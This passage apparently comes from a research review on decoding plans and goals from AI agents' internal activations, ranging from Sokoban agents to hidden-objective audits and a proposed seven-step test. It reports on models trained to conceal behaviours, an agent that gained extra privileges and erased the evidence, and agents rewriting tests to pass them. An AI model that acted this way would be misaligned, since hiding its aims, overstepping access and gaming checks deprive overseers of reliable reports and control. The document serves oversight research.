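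When the team drew the decoded answers on the board, the answers usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, with occasional gaps. In some levels, the decoded route first followed an obvious path that was blocked, then changed to a longer one. When the team made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded routes came to match its later moves better.

The team tested whether the agent used these routes by building levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and a direction pointing into the long route to the activations for its first square. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so when the team added random directions of similar size instead.

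| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random directions varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so some random directions must have worked quite often. The levels were also hand-built, with 25 designs of each type rotated and reflected to make 200. Even so, the results are strong evidence that the network has a plan and acts on it.

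Replay decoding uses place fields estimated from the rat's current position, whereas these probes have to be trained on what the agent does later. The researchers also had to guess which properties of a square to look for. But they didn't need a transition matrix to join the steps, because the network represents the whole route at once, laid out in space. A hidden Markov model might still help describe how the plan changes over time, for instance by separating periods when the network is extending a route from periods when it is abandoning one.

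### How the network extends and revises its plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, reverse-engineered a network of the same design and found they could read its plan without probes. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square. In 59 of them, a high value at a square means the agent or a box will move in a particular direction from there.

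The network's weights build a plan in these channels as follows:

- Some weights start short pieces of path next to the boxes and targets.
- Others extend each piece one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
- Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. These spread back along a path and erase it, so that an alternative can take over.
- If two routes compete at the same square, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

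Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut the share by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

Taufeeque and colleagues also compared changing the channels directly with changing activations along a probe's direction. Changing the channels for the agent's own movement made it take a different action 53.2 per cent of the time, compared with only 20.7 per cent for the matching probe. For box movements the rates were closer, at 86.3 and 82.5 per cent. They think the probes had also picked up channels that correlate with the plan but don't affect it. A probe can therefore predict an agent's moves well without reliably identifying what produces them.

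The same analysis showed that the network's path channels don't represent a route's length as a penalty, even though training had penalised the network for every step. The network normally takes the shorter route because it finishes connecting that route first, and the researchers used this fact to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. An observer who saw it usually take short routes would probably conclude that it values them, and decoding its routes in ordinary levels would not have shown otherwise.

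*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, October 2026) tested whether AI agents could repeat the original Sokoban study. A group of agents working in an environment called Station received the trained network and the research question but not the results. On average, they recovered 8.33 of the 11 main findings. They did best at probing and missed the finding that the network plans both forwards and backwards. Other AI research systems recovered only 6 to 19 per cent of the findings, apparently because they chose unsuitable properties to probe for early on. The study shows how much this kind of decoding depends on the initial choice of properties, though it adds nothing new about how the network plans.

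### Decoding a language model's route

A language-model agent often writes out a plan, but the text can be misleading. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) gives an example from noughts and crosses, in which a model wrote that the board had two noughts and one empty square when it had one nought and six empty squares. The model still chose the best move, so it probably didn't base the move on the analysis it wrote.

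In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for plans in the agent's activations instead. The agent, GPT-OSS-20B, had to reach a goal square in grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. It received the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time, after reasoning in words.

The team trained a decoder to predict the agent's first ten moves from the activations at three tokens. They did this once with tokens from just before the reasoning began and once with tokens from just before the first move. The decoder predicted all ten moves at once so that no prediction could depend on another. A decoder that predicts moves one by one can learn, for example, that a move to the right is usually followed by another, and might then use its earlier guesses to construct a sensible route that isn't in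 the activations.

The researchers counted a prediction as correct only if every move up to a given point was right. The table shows the results for their best decoder.

| Moves that must all be right | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| 5 | 7.3% | lower | 0.1% |
| 6 | 5.0% | lower | 0.02% |
| 7 | 3.8% | lower | 0.006% |

Activations from after the reasoning gave better predictions than those from before it for up to four moves, but worse predictions for five or more. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the network's activations from the general layout towards the next move. Another possibility is that the rest of the plan is now in the written reasoning, where the network can retrieve it through attention when needed.

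Random guessing is a weak baseline for the longer sequences, because routes are not random. If the agent keeps going in the same direction with probability 0.7 at each step, a decoder that gets the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time and repeats it would get five moves right about 10 per cent of the time (0.415 × 0.7⁴), compared with the actual decoder's 7.3 per cent. The actual decoder could be repeating one move even though it predicts all ten at once, since it can base every prediction on the same direction in the activations. The result is therefore good evidence that the activations contain the next move, but weak evidence that they contain a route. A larger decoder did no better overall, which suggests that the decoder wasn't solving the maze itself.

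The causal evidence is weak too. The team copied in activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was on a different square. This changed the agent's moves only when they copied the activations at every layer at once, either at the tokens describing the grid or at the last token before the move. Changing a single layer at the formatting tokens, where their probes had decoded the grid's layout, had no effect.

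Those probes also located the goal square to within about two squares, on average. But the prompt shows where the goal is, so this doesn't establish that the agent has adopted it as a goal. The agent's behaviour was more informative. When the grid contained a key that opened nothing, the agent picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

All of this evidence comes from single moments at the start or end of the reasoning. If the plan does narrow to the next move, a model that followed the activations from sentence to sentence could show when it narrows and whether it does so gradually.

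### When the agent doesn't take the move that the probe prefers

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, decoded how good each available action was, instead of which one the agent would take. They tested three language models on a 5 by 5 grid in which the agent saw only the neighbouring squares. An action's value depended on how far from the goal it would leave the agent, given what the agent had seen so far.

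A linear probe ranked the best move first in at least 97 per cent of situations, while the agents chose a worse move in 36 to 59 per cent. The agent was right and the probe wrong in less than 2 per cent. In a simulated online shop, where the probe compared pairs of products to click on, it was right and the agent wrong in 40 to 44 per cent of cases. These probes would therefore often be wrong about what the agent would do next. Similarly, the rats in Gillespie and colleagues' study replayed the correct arm before choosing the wrong one.

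Pushing activations along the probe's direction had small and inconsistent effects. The team got better results by pushing along the difference in activations between matched situations in which the actions' values differ. Using the probe to decide when to push, they raised one model's average score in the shop from 0.358 to 0.452. In the grid, however, the matched situations differed in whether a particular square was blocked, so the push may have worked by making the model represent the square as blocked rather than by changing a separate estimate of value.

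These agents often got stuck in loops, alternating between the same two actions. The smallest did so in 81 per cent of its grid runs. A sequence model might show whether the decoded values also alternate during these loops or keep favouring a way out that the agent never takes.

### Does a language model plan its rhymes?

The best-known evidence of planning in ordinary text comes from a couplet that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" that were active before the model began the second line. When they changed these features, both the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed.

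Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that this kind of intervention is essential. A probe could easily predict the future output of a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6, but counting in this way requires no planning. They say that a model is planning only if it has an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning.** The representation causes the model to produce that word at least two tokens later.
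- **Backward planning.** It also causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for it.

For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose "a" or "an" before it writes "accountant". If a representation of "accountant" leads it to write "an", both conditions are met.

Hanna and Ameisen tested this on five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. They used transcoders, which are small networks that stand in for part of each layer and express its computation as a few active features. The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the largest reliably chose "an" when it was needed, doing so more than 80 per cent of the time. Switching off the features for the planned word made the correct "an" less likely, and multiplying their activity by five made it more likely when the model had failed. Boosting random features did not help.

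The results for couplets were weaker. At the end of the first line, the team replaced the features for one rhyme with those for another. The larger models then produced the new rhyme up to about 40 per cent of the time, which meets the first condition. But the words they wrote before the rhyme did not make it any easier to reach, so the results did not meet the second condition. The largest model prepared for a short phrase such as "in the night" in only a small minority of couplets.

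Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found the same gap between decoding and use in a wider range of models. In the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models they tested, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activation at the line break. They then replaced that activation with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time, though the confidence interval was wide (48 to 78 per cent) because there were only five pairs of prompts. In every other model, the replacement had almost no effect. Those models relied on the last word of the first line, and the line break probably contained information about the rhyme only because attention had copied it there.

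In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) ranks evidence about reasoning similarly, treating results from probes alone as only suggestive.

A plan for one word has no sequence to decode, so a hidden Markov model would add little in these experiments. Models that reason in vectors instead of words seem better suited to one. Before answering, they feed an activation back in as the next input several times, which produces an ordered series of unwritten steps. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, found that a linear map could turn these vectors into close matches for the activations of written reasoning steps.

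But the vectors had little influence on the answers. Moving the whole series from one problem to another changed only 2.5 per cent of answers, compared with 95 per cent when the team moved written reasoning. Deleting all the vectors changed 10.7 per cent. A sequence decoded from these models might therefore look a lot like a plan but have little effect on their answers.

### Audits for hidden objectives

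Researchers can test whether a method can find a goal by training a goal into a model and seeing whether an auditor using the method discovers it. This resembles adding artificial replay to a real recording, because in both cases the researchers know the right answer.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. They trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. Another AI model acted as the auditor, and could question the target model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any was right.

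The auditor succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tools used another model to generate many varied prompts, without reading activations. The most effective of these had the target continue pieces of plain text, and it raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had gone through the weaker kind of training against confession. These tools made almost no difference for models that had learned from example conversations. One tool, which pushed activations in a direction associated with honesty, lowered the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent.

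Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful evidence that the auditor failed to use or could not separate from noise, so these figures may understate what the activations contain.

The test may also be easier or harder than finding a goal that nobody deliberately trained into the model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results can depend heavily on how researchers trained the behaviour in, and that nobody knows whether those results carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. Many of the 14 behaviours are closer to habits than to goals, since a model can, for example, flatter everyone without adjusting its steps to reach any outcome.

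A hidden objective of this kind is a fixed property of the model, so it would correspond to a latent state that never changes during a run. Modelling transitions wouldn't help identify the objective, but could help show when it starts to affect what the agent does.

### Describing activations in words

Some newer tools translate activations into English, so the researcher doesn't have to decide in advance which properties to look for. An activation oracle is a copy of the language model trained to answer questions about activations inserted into its prompt. It learns from questions with known answers, such as what a hidden instruction was. An auditor can then ask it, "What is this model's hidden goal?" *Activation Oracles* (2025) introduced these tools and tested them on models with secrets. It reports that their answers matched or beat those of specialised tools on most tasks.

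Later studies found serious problems:

- In a game where the model conceals a secret word, oracles gave the right word in 17 to 65 per cent of samples, according to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026). They also gave no reliable sign of when they were wrong.
- *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that answers were often too vague to check, and that oracles made up details when pressed. Many apparent successes came from paraphrasing the text near the activation.
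- An oracle is normally a copy of the model from before it acquired the unwanted behaviour. The LessWrong post *activation oracles significantly underperform without a safe …* reports that oracles made from a model that already had the behaviour rarely detected it.

Better training data helps with the vagueness and invented details, but *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes the gains as modest.

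A natural language autoencoder needs no known answers, as *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. One describes an activation h in words, and the other uses only that description to produce a reconstruction, ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h, and the usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

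1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation and E is an average over many examples. The team's autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A high score doesn't mean that a description is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the training objective doesn't require the description to relate to the activation's content, so the two copies could in principle use a private code. The researchers discourage this by starting both copies on ordinary summaries and penalising the describer for drifting away from normal English. The descriptions still contain false details, such as naming a king when the text mentions only his dynasty.

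Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their method on the carrot couplet with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The method's description of the model's activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words, and converted both versions back into activations. Adding the difference between the two to the model's activation changed the rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house". When AI auditors examined a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, those with such descriptions found the root cause of the misalignment more often than those without.

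Developers already use the method on unreleased models in which nobody has planted a goal. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that found a way to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. The method's descriptions presented the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. This is probably the closest anyone has come to reading an unplanted goal from an agent's activations. But the model that writes the descriptions can also infer a motive from the agent's actions, as anyone who saw them might, so the description may reflect those actions and not a separate representation of the agent's aim.

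Comparing such descriptions across successive tokens could make them more reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. A hidden Markov model uses neighbouring observations similarly. Suppose descriptions mention avoiding detection at 60 per cent of tokens when the agent has that aim and at 20 per cent when it doesn't. One mention would multiply the odds that the agent has the aim by three, and four independent mentions would multiply them by 81. Neighbouring activations overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but repeated mentions could still add evidence in a model that allowed for the overlap.

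Describing every token of a long run takes a lot of compute, so *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tries averaging activations over many tokens. Averaging loses the order of events within those tokens, so the average might show that an agent aimed to avoid detection, but not whether that aim came before or after a break-in.

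## When would a decoded state sequence count as a plan or a goal?

Suppose we fit a hidden Markov model to a coding agent's activations, and one latent state recurs across runs as the agent repairs programs. That state could be any of four things.

| What the state may be | Example from a run | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| A feature of the input | The agent is reading an error message about dates | It appears whenever such text does, whatever the task |
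| A stage of work | The agent is looking for the fault | It appears during that kind of work and leaves the next step open |
| A step in a plan | The agent is still reading the error message, but its activations already represent editing the date function | It appears before the step, and changing it changes what the agent does |
| A goal | The agent is trying to get the test to pass, by whatever means | It stays the same when the agent has to change its steps |

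In ordinary runs, it is hard to tell whether a latent state tracks the text an agent is reading or what the agent is trying to do, because the two tend to occur together. For example, error messages mostly appear while the agent is looking for a fault, so a state that tracks the text of the messages would look much like one that tracks the search.

It helps to give the goal and the plan separate variables, as *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) does. In its model, an agent has one goal, g, for the whole run. At each step, the plan pₜ depends on the current situation sₜ, the previous plan and the goal, with probability P(pₜ | sₜ, pₜ₋₁, g). The action aₜ depends only on the situation and the plan, with probability P(aₜ | sₜ, pₜ). The plan can therefore change with the situation while the goal stays fixed. But if researchers fitted such a model to activations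 without labels, g could represent anything that stays constant during a run, such as the programming language.

### Why actions leave the goal open

Researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. They describe the goal as a reward function, which gives each step a number, and look for one that makes the observed behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, pointed out that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for every step always fits, because it makes any behaviour optimal.

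Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward function leave the observed data the same. One of them, known since the 1990s, adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′. Here γ is the factor by which a reward loses value with each step of delay, and Φ can be any function of the situation that is zero at the end of the task.

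Suppose an agent opens a file and then gets a test to pass, earning 0 for the first step and 1 for the second. If γ is 0.9, the discounted total is 0.9. Now let Φ be 2 while the file is open and 0 otherwise. The first step earns 1.8 and the second earns −1, but the discounted total is still 1.8 − 0.9 = 0.9. The agent would behave exactly as before, even though the new rewards make it look as if it likes opening files and dislikes passing tests.

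That ambiguity is harmless because the same behaviour is optimal under both reward functions in every environment. A more worrying ambiguity arises when the agent can't take some steps in the environment where researchers observe it. If the test file is locked, researchers can't tell from the agent's behaviour how much it would value rewriting the file. Its developers might find out only after someone unlocks the file.

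Watching an agent in sufficiently different environments can help resolve the ambiguity if the agent gains something from keeping its choices varied (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021). *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example where the choice of environment matters: feedback from one environment produces a reward function that works in both, while even unlimited feedback from the other does not. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derived bounds on how well anyone can predict what an agent will do in a new environment from its behaviour alone, even if an internal model of the world guides its actions.

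### Plans from a list, strategies and intentions

One way to deal with the ambiguity is to list the possible plans beforehand. *Policy Recognition in the Abstract Hidden Markov Model* (Bui, Venkatesh and West, 2002) does this using a hidden Markov model with several layers. A plan at the top selects a smaller plan below it, and so on down to single actions. In one demonstration, six cameras tracked people through a corridor, a laboratory and two offices. Someone near a particular server might be using it or just walking past, so the model had a separate low-level plan for each possibility.

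The researchers gave the model this whole hierarchy in advance. With a coding agent, they could list "get a working program" and "get a passing test", and the model would estimate the probability of each. But if the agent's real goal was to finish as quickly as possible, the model would still assign probability only to the two listed goals.

Learning the states from behaviour avoids the need for a list, but the states may not be goals. Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, fitted a hidden Markov model to the choices of 37 mice. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and a mouse earned water by turning a wheel the correct way. In each latent state, the probability of choosing right was

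1 / (1 + exp(−w · x))

where x contains the pattern's side and contrast, a constant, and the mouse's previous choice and the pattern's previous side. The weights w differ between states.

Three states described most of the mice well. In the "engaged" state, the pattern largely determined the choice. In the other two, the mouse favoured the left or the right. The median mouse was engaged on 69 per cent of trials, typically for about 24 trials in a row. One example mouse chose correctly 90 per cent of the time when engaged and about 60 per cent of the time otherwise.

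Response times, which the team had not used to fit the model, differed between the engaged and biased states in all 37 mice. This is good evidence that the states are more than a product of the fitting. But the states are strategies, and a mouse could want water equally in all three. Ashwood and colleagues leave open why the biased states exist, and suggest exploration or incomplete learning among the possible reasons.

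In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) tried to make latent states more like goals by giving each state its own reward function. They first tested their method on a simulated agent that headed for one corner of a grid until barriers had frustrated it often enough, then switched to another corner. The method recovered both goals and tracked the build-up of frustration. In recordings of ten thirsty mice in a labyrinth, it found states that the team interpreted as seeking water, going home and exploring, though a penalty on frequent switching helped make these states last.

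Fitting a reward function to a latent state doesn't make the state a goal. When the team applied the method to people steering a robot arm, the states were approaching an object, grasping it, carrying it and staying idle. These are stages of work, since a person would go through the first three whether the goal was to set a table or clear it.

### Two goals that share six steps

An agent's activations might distinguish between goals that lead to the same actions. Suppose the program-repairing agent from the first section is equally likely to have the goal of producing a working program or just passing the test, and that both goals lead to the same six actions, ending with an attempted repair and another run of the test. Observing those actions leaves the probability of each goal at 50%.

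Suppose the activations at each step favour the true goal by 1.5 to 1. If the six readings are independent, their odds multiply to 1.5⁶, or about 11.4 to 1.

| Evidence from the six steps | Probability of the true goal |
|---|---|
| Actions only | 50% |
| Six independent readings, all favouring the true goal | 92% |
| Six independent readings, one favouring the wrong goal | 84% |
| Six copies of a single reading | 60% |

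The last row could easily apply to a real agent, since successive activations overlap, but a hidden Markov model that assumes independence would still assign a probability of 92 per cent. If the single reading points to the right goal in 60 per cent of runs, the model would assign 92 per cent to the wrong goal in the other 40 per cent. To check how far to trust these probabilities, researchers need agents whose goals they already know.

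### A test for an AI agent

The following test has seven steps. Researchers have carried out versions of several steps in separate studies, but the combined test is a proposal.

| Step | Rival explanation it addresses | Result that would count against the method |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Train agents with known goals | Researchers have read a goal into the states afterwards | The decoder can't tell the goals apart |
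| 2. Fit on some tasks and test on others | The states represent a topic or a type of file | Accuracy falls to chance on new tasks |
| 3a. Scramble the order of steps | The sequence comes from averages or from the fitting | The plan decodes equally well from scrambled runs |
| 3b. Scramble the goal labels | The decoder has learned chance differences between agents | False labels work as well as true ones |
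| 4. Insert known plan segments into ordinary runs | The decoder found no plan because it is insensitive | It misses most of the inserted plans, or finds as many where there are none |
| 5. Check the decoded goal independently | The decoder has found a by-product of training that doesn't affect behaviour | The decoded goal doesn't predict what the agent does when the goals conflict |
| 6. Move an obstacle | The state is a habit, or mixes the plan with the goal | The decoded plan stays on a blocked route, or the decoded goal changes too |
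| 7. Edit the decoded state | The information is present but unused | Behaviour doesn't change, or random edits change it as much |

For step 1, researchers would train several copies of one language model as coding agents. Half would earn reward for a working program, as judged by hidden checks, and half for getting the visible test to pass. In most tasks a correct fix would earn either reward, so the two groups should behave alike.

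However, rewarding a goal in training doesn't guarantee that a model will adopt it. Training penalised Taufeeque and colleagues' Sokoban network for every move, yet its path channels did not represent a route's length as a penalty. Researchers should therefore confirm that the two groups act differently when an honest repair is impossible. Sheshadri and colleagues have trained hidden behaviours into language models, but this matched pair of goals is still a proposal.

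In step 2, the decoder would be trained on some agents working on, say, date errors, and tested on different agents working on lost network connections. The agents need to be different because each training run gives a network distinctive features that a decoder could learn to recognise. Arghal and colleagues tested behaviour in a similar way by reflecting, rotating and transposing their grids and swapping the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected how well the agent moved. Using such changes to test a goal decoder is a proposal.

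The two scrambles in step 3 test different things. Scrambling the steps should ruin the decoding of a plan, because a plan has an order, but it may not affect the decoding of a goal that stays the same throughout. Harrasse and colleagues scrambled the steps of written reasoning, but a stricter test would also require retraining the encoder.

The label scramble proposed here has to assign false goals to whole agents, because all of an agent's runs share one goal. With three agents for each of two goals, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels. Two of them, the true assignment and the one with the goals swapped, separate the groups perfectly, so the lowest significance level that even a perfect decoder could reach is 10 per cent. With four agents for each goal, there are 70 assignments and the lowest level is 2.9 per cent.

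Researchers would also need scrambled runs to estimate the false positive rate, and they should scramble them differently from the data used to set the detection threshold. Takigawa and colleagues substantially underestimated a replay detector's false positive rate when they used the same kind of scrambling for both.

Step 4 is a proposal for AI agents, adapted from the method Kern and colleagues used on human brain recordings. Researchers would record activations while an agent opens a file, edits it and runs a test, then add them in that order to saved activations from an unrelated task. Varying the strength and number of the added activations would show how faint a plan the decoder can detect. As in the brain study, the background should be real recorded activity. Even then, the inserted steps might be easier to detect than a plan the agent has not yet carried out.

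For step 5, the decoder would have to identify the goal from the six shared steps. Researchers would then see what the agent does when its repair fails and the test file is unlocked. They could also use the score in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which measures how well a system's behaviour fits the hypothesis that it is pursuing a given goal. The score can distinguish the two goals only on tasks where they conflict, because both predict the six shared actions equally well.

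Arghal and colleagues ran a related check on their grid agent, using a map of the grid that they had decoded from its activations. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, which suggests that the agent often misjudged the grid while still heading for the goal. However, some wrong moves would be right on an inaccurate map by chance. In a nearly open grid, where two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, chance might make half of the wrong moves right on the map, compared with the 88 per cent observed. In mazes with a single route, chance might make a quarter of them right, compared with only 37 per cent observed. Predicting a coding agent's choice between two conflicting goals is still a proposal.

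The obstacle in step 6 could be a file that becomes read-only just as the agent is about to edit it. The decoded plan should switch to another repair, such as changing the code that calls the date function, while the decoded goal stays the same. Widloski and Foster used barriers to test for the change of plan in rats' replayed routes. Guiomar and colleagues blocked up to three buttons per round in their four-button game so that players could not keep pressing a favourite. Language models followed the best strategy less closely than people did, especially when the most probable button was blocked. An agent that fails to get around an obstacle may therefore lack the skill rather than the goal, so researchers should choose obstacles they know it can handle. Tracking a coding agent's decoded plan and goal through such changes is a proposal.

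In step 7, researchers would edit the activations at the agent's third step so that the decoded goal changes from a working program to a passing test. Because both goals call for the same first six steps, the agent should carry on as before and rewrite the test only after its repair fails. If its behaviour changes at once, the edit has probably altered something other than the goal.

An edit might also make the command to rewrite the test more probable without affecting any goal. Hanna and Ameisen checked for a similar shortcut in the task where a model chooses between "a" and "an". They boosted the features for the planned word while freezing all the others, which left only the direct effect on the next word. This effect was much weaker than the effect without freezing, so the features must have worked largely through other features. Bush and colleagues have successfully edited a plan in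 Sokoban, but editing a goal and waiting for a delayed effect remains a proposal.

Even if an agent passed all seven steps, its goal would still be partly undetermined. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether a mouse that heads for some cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. A coding agent might likewise aim to pass this test, every test, or every test before the user returns. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that attempts to measure it show only how well a formal model fits the system.

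Their objection is strong against a claim to have found an agent's one true goal, but weaker against a comparison of two goals that lead to different actions. Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity does no harm if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same outcome in the intended application. A developer who wants to know whether an agent will tamper with its tests only has to distinguish the goals that lead to tampering from those that don't.
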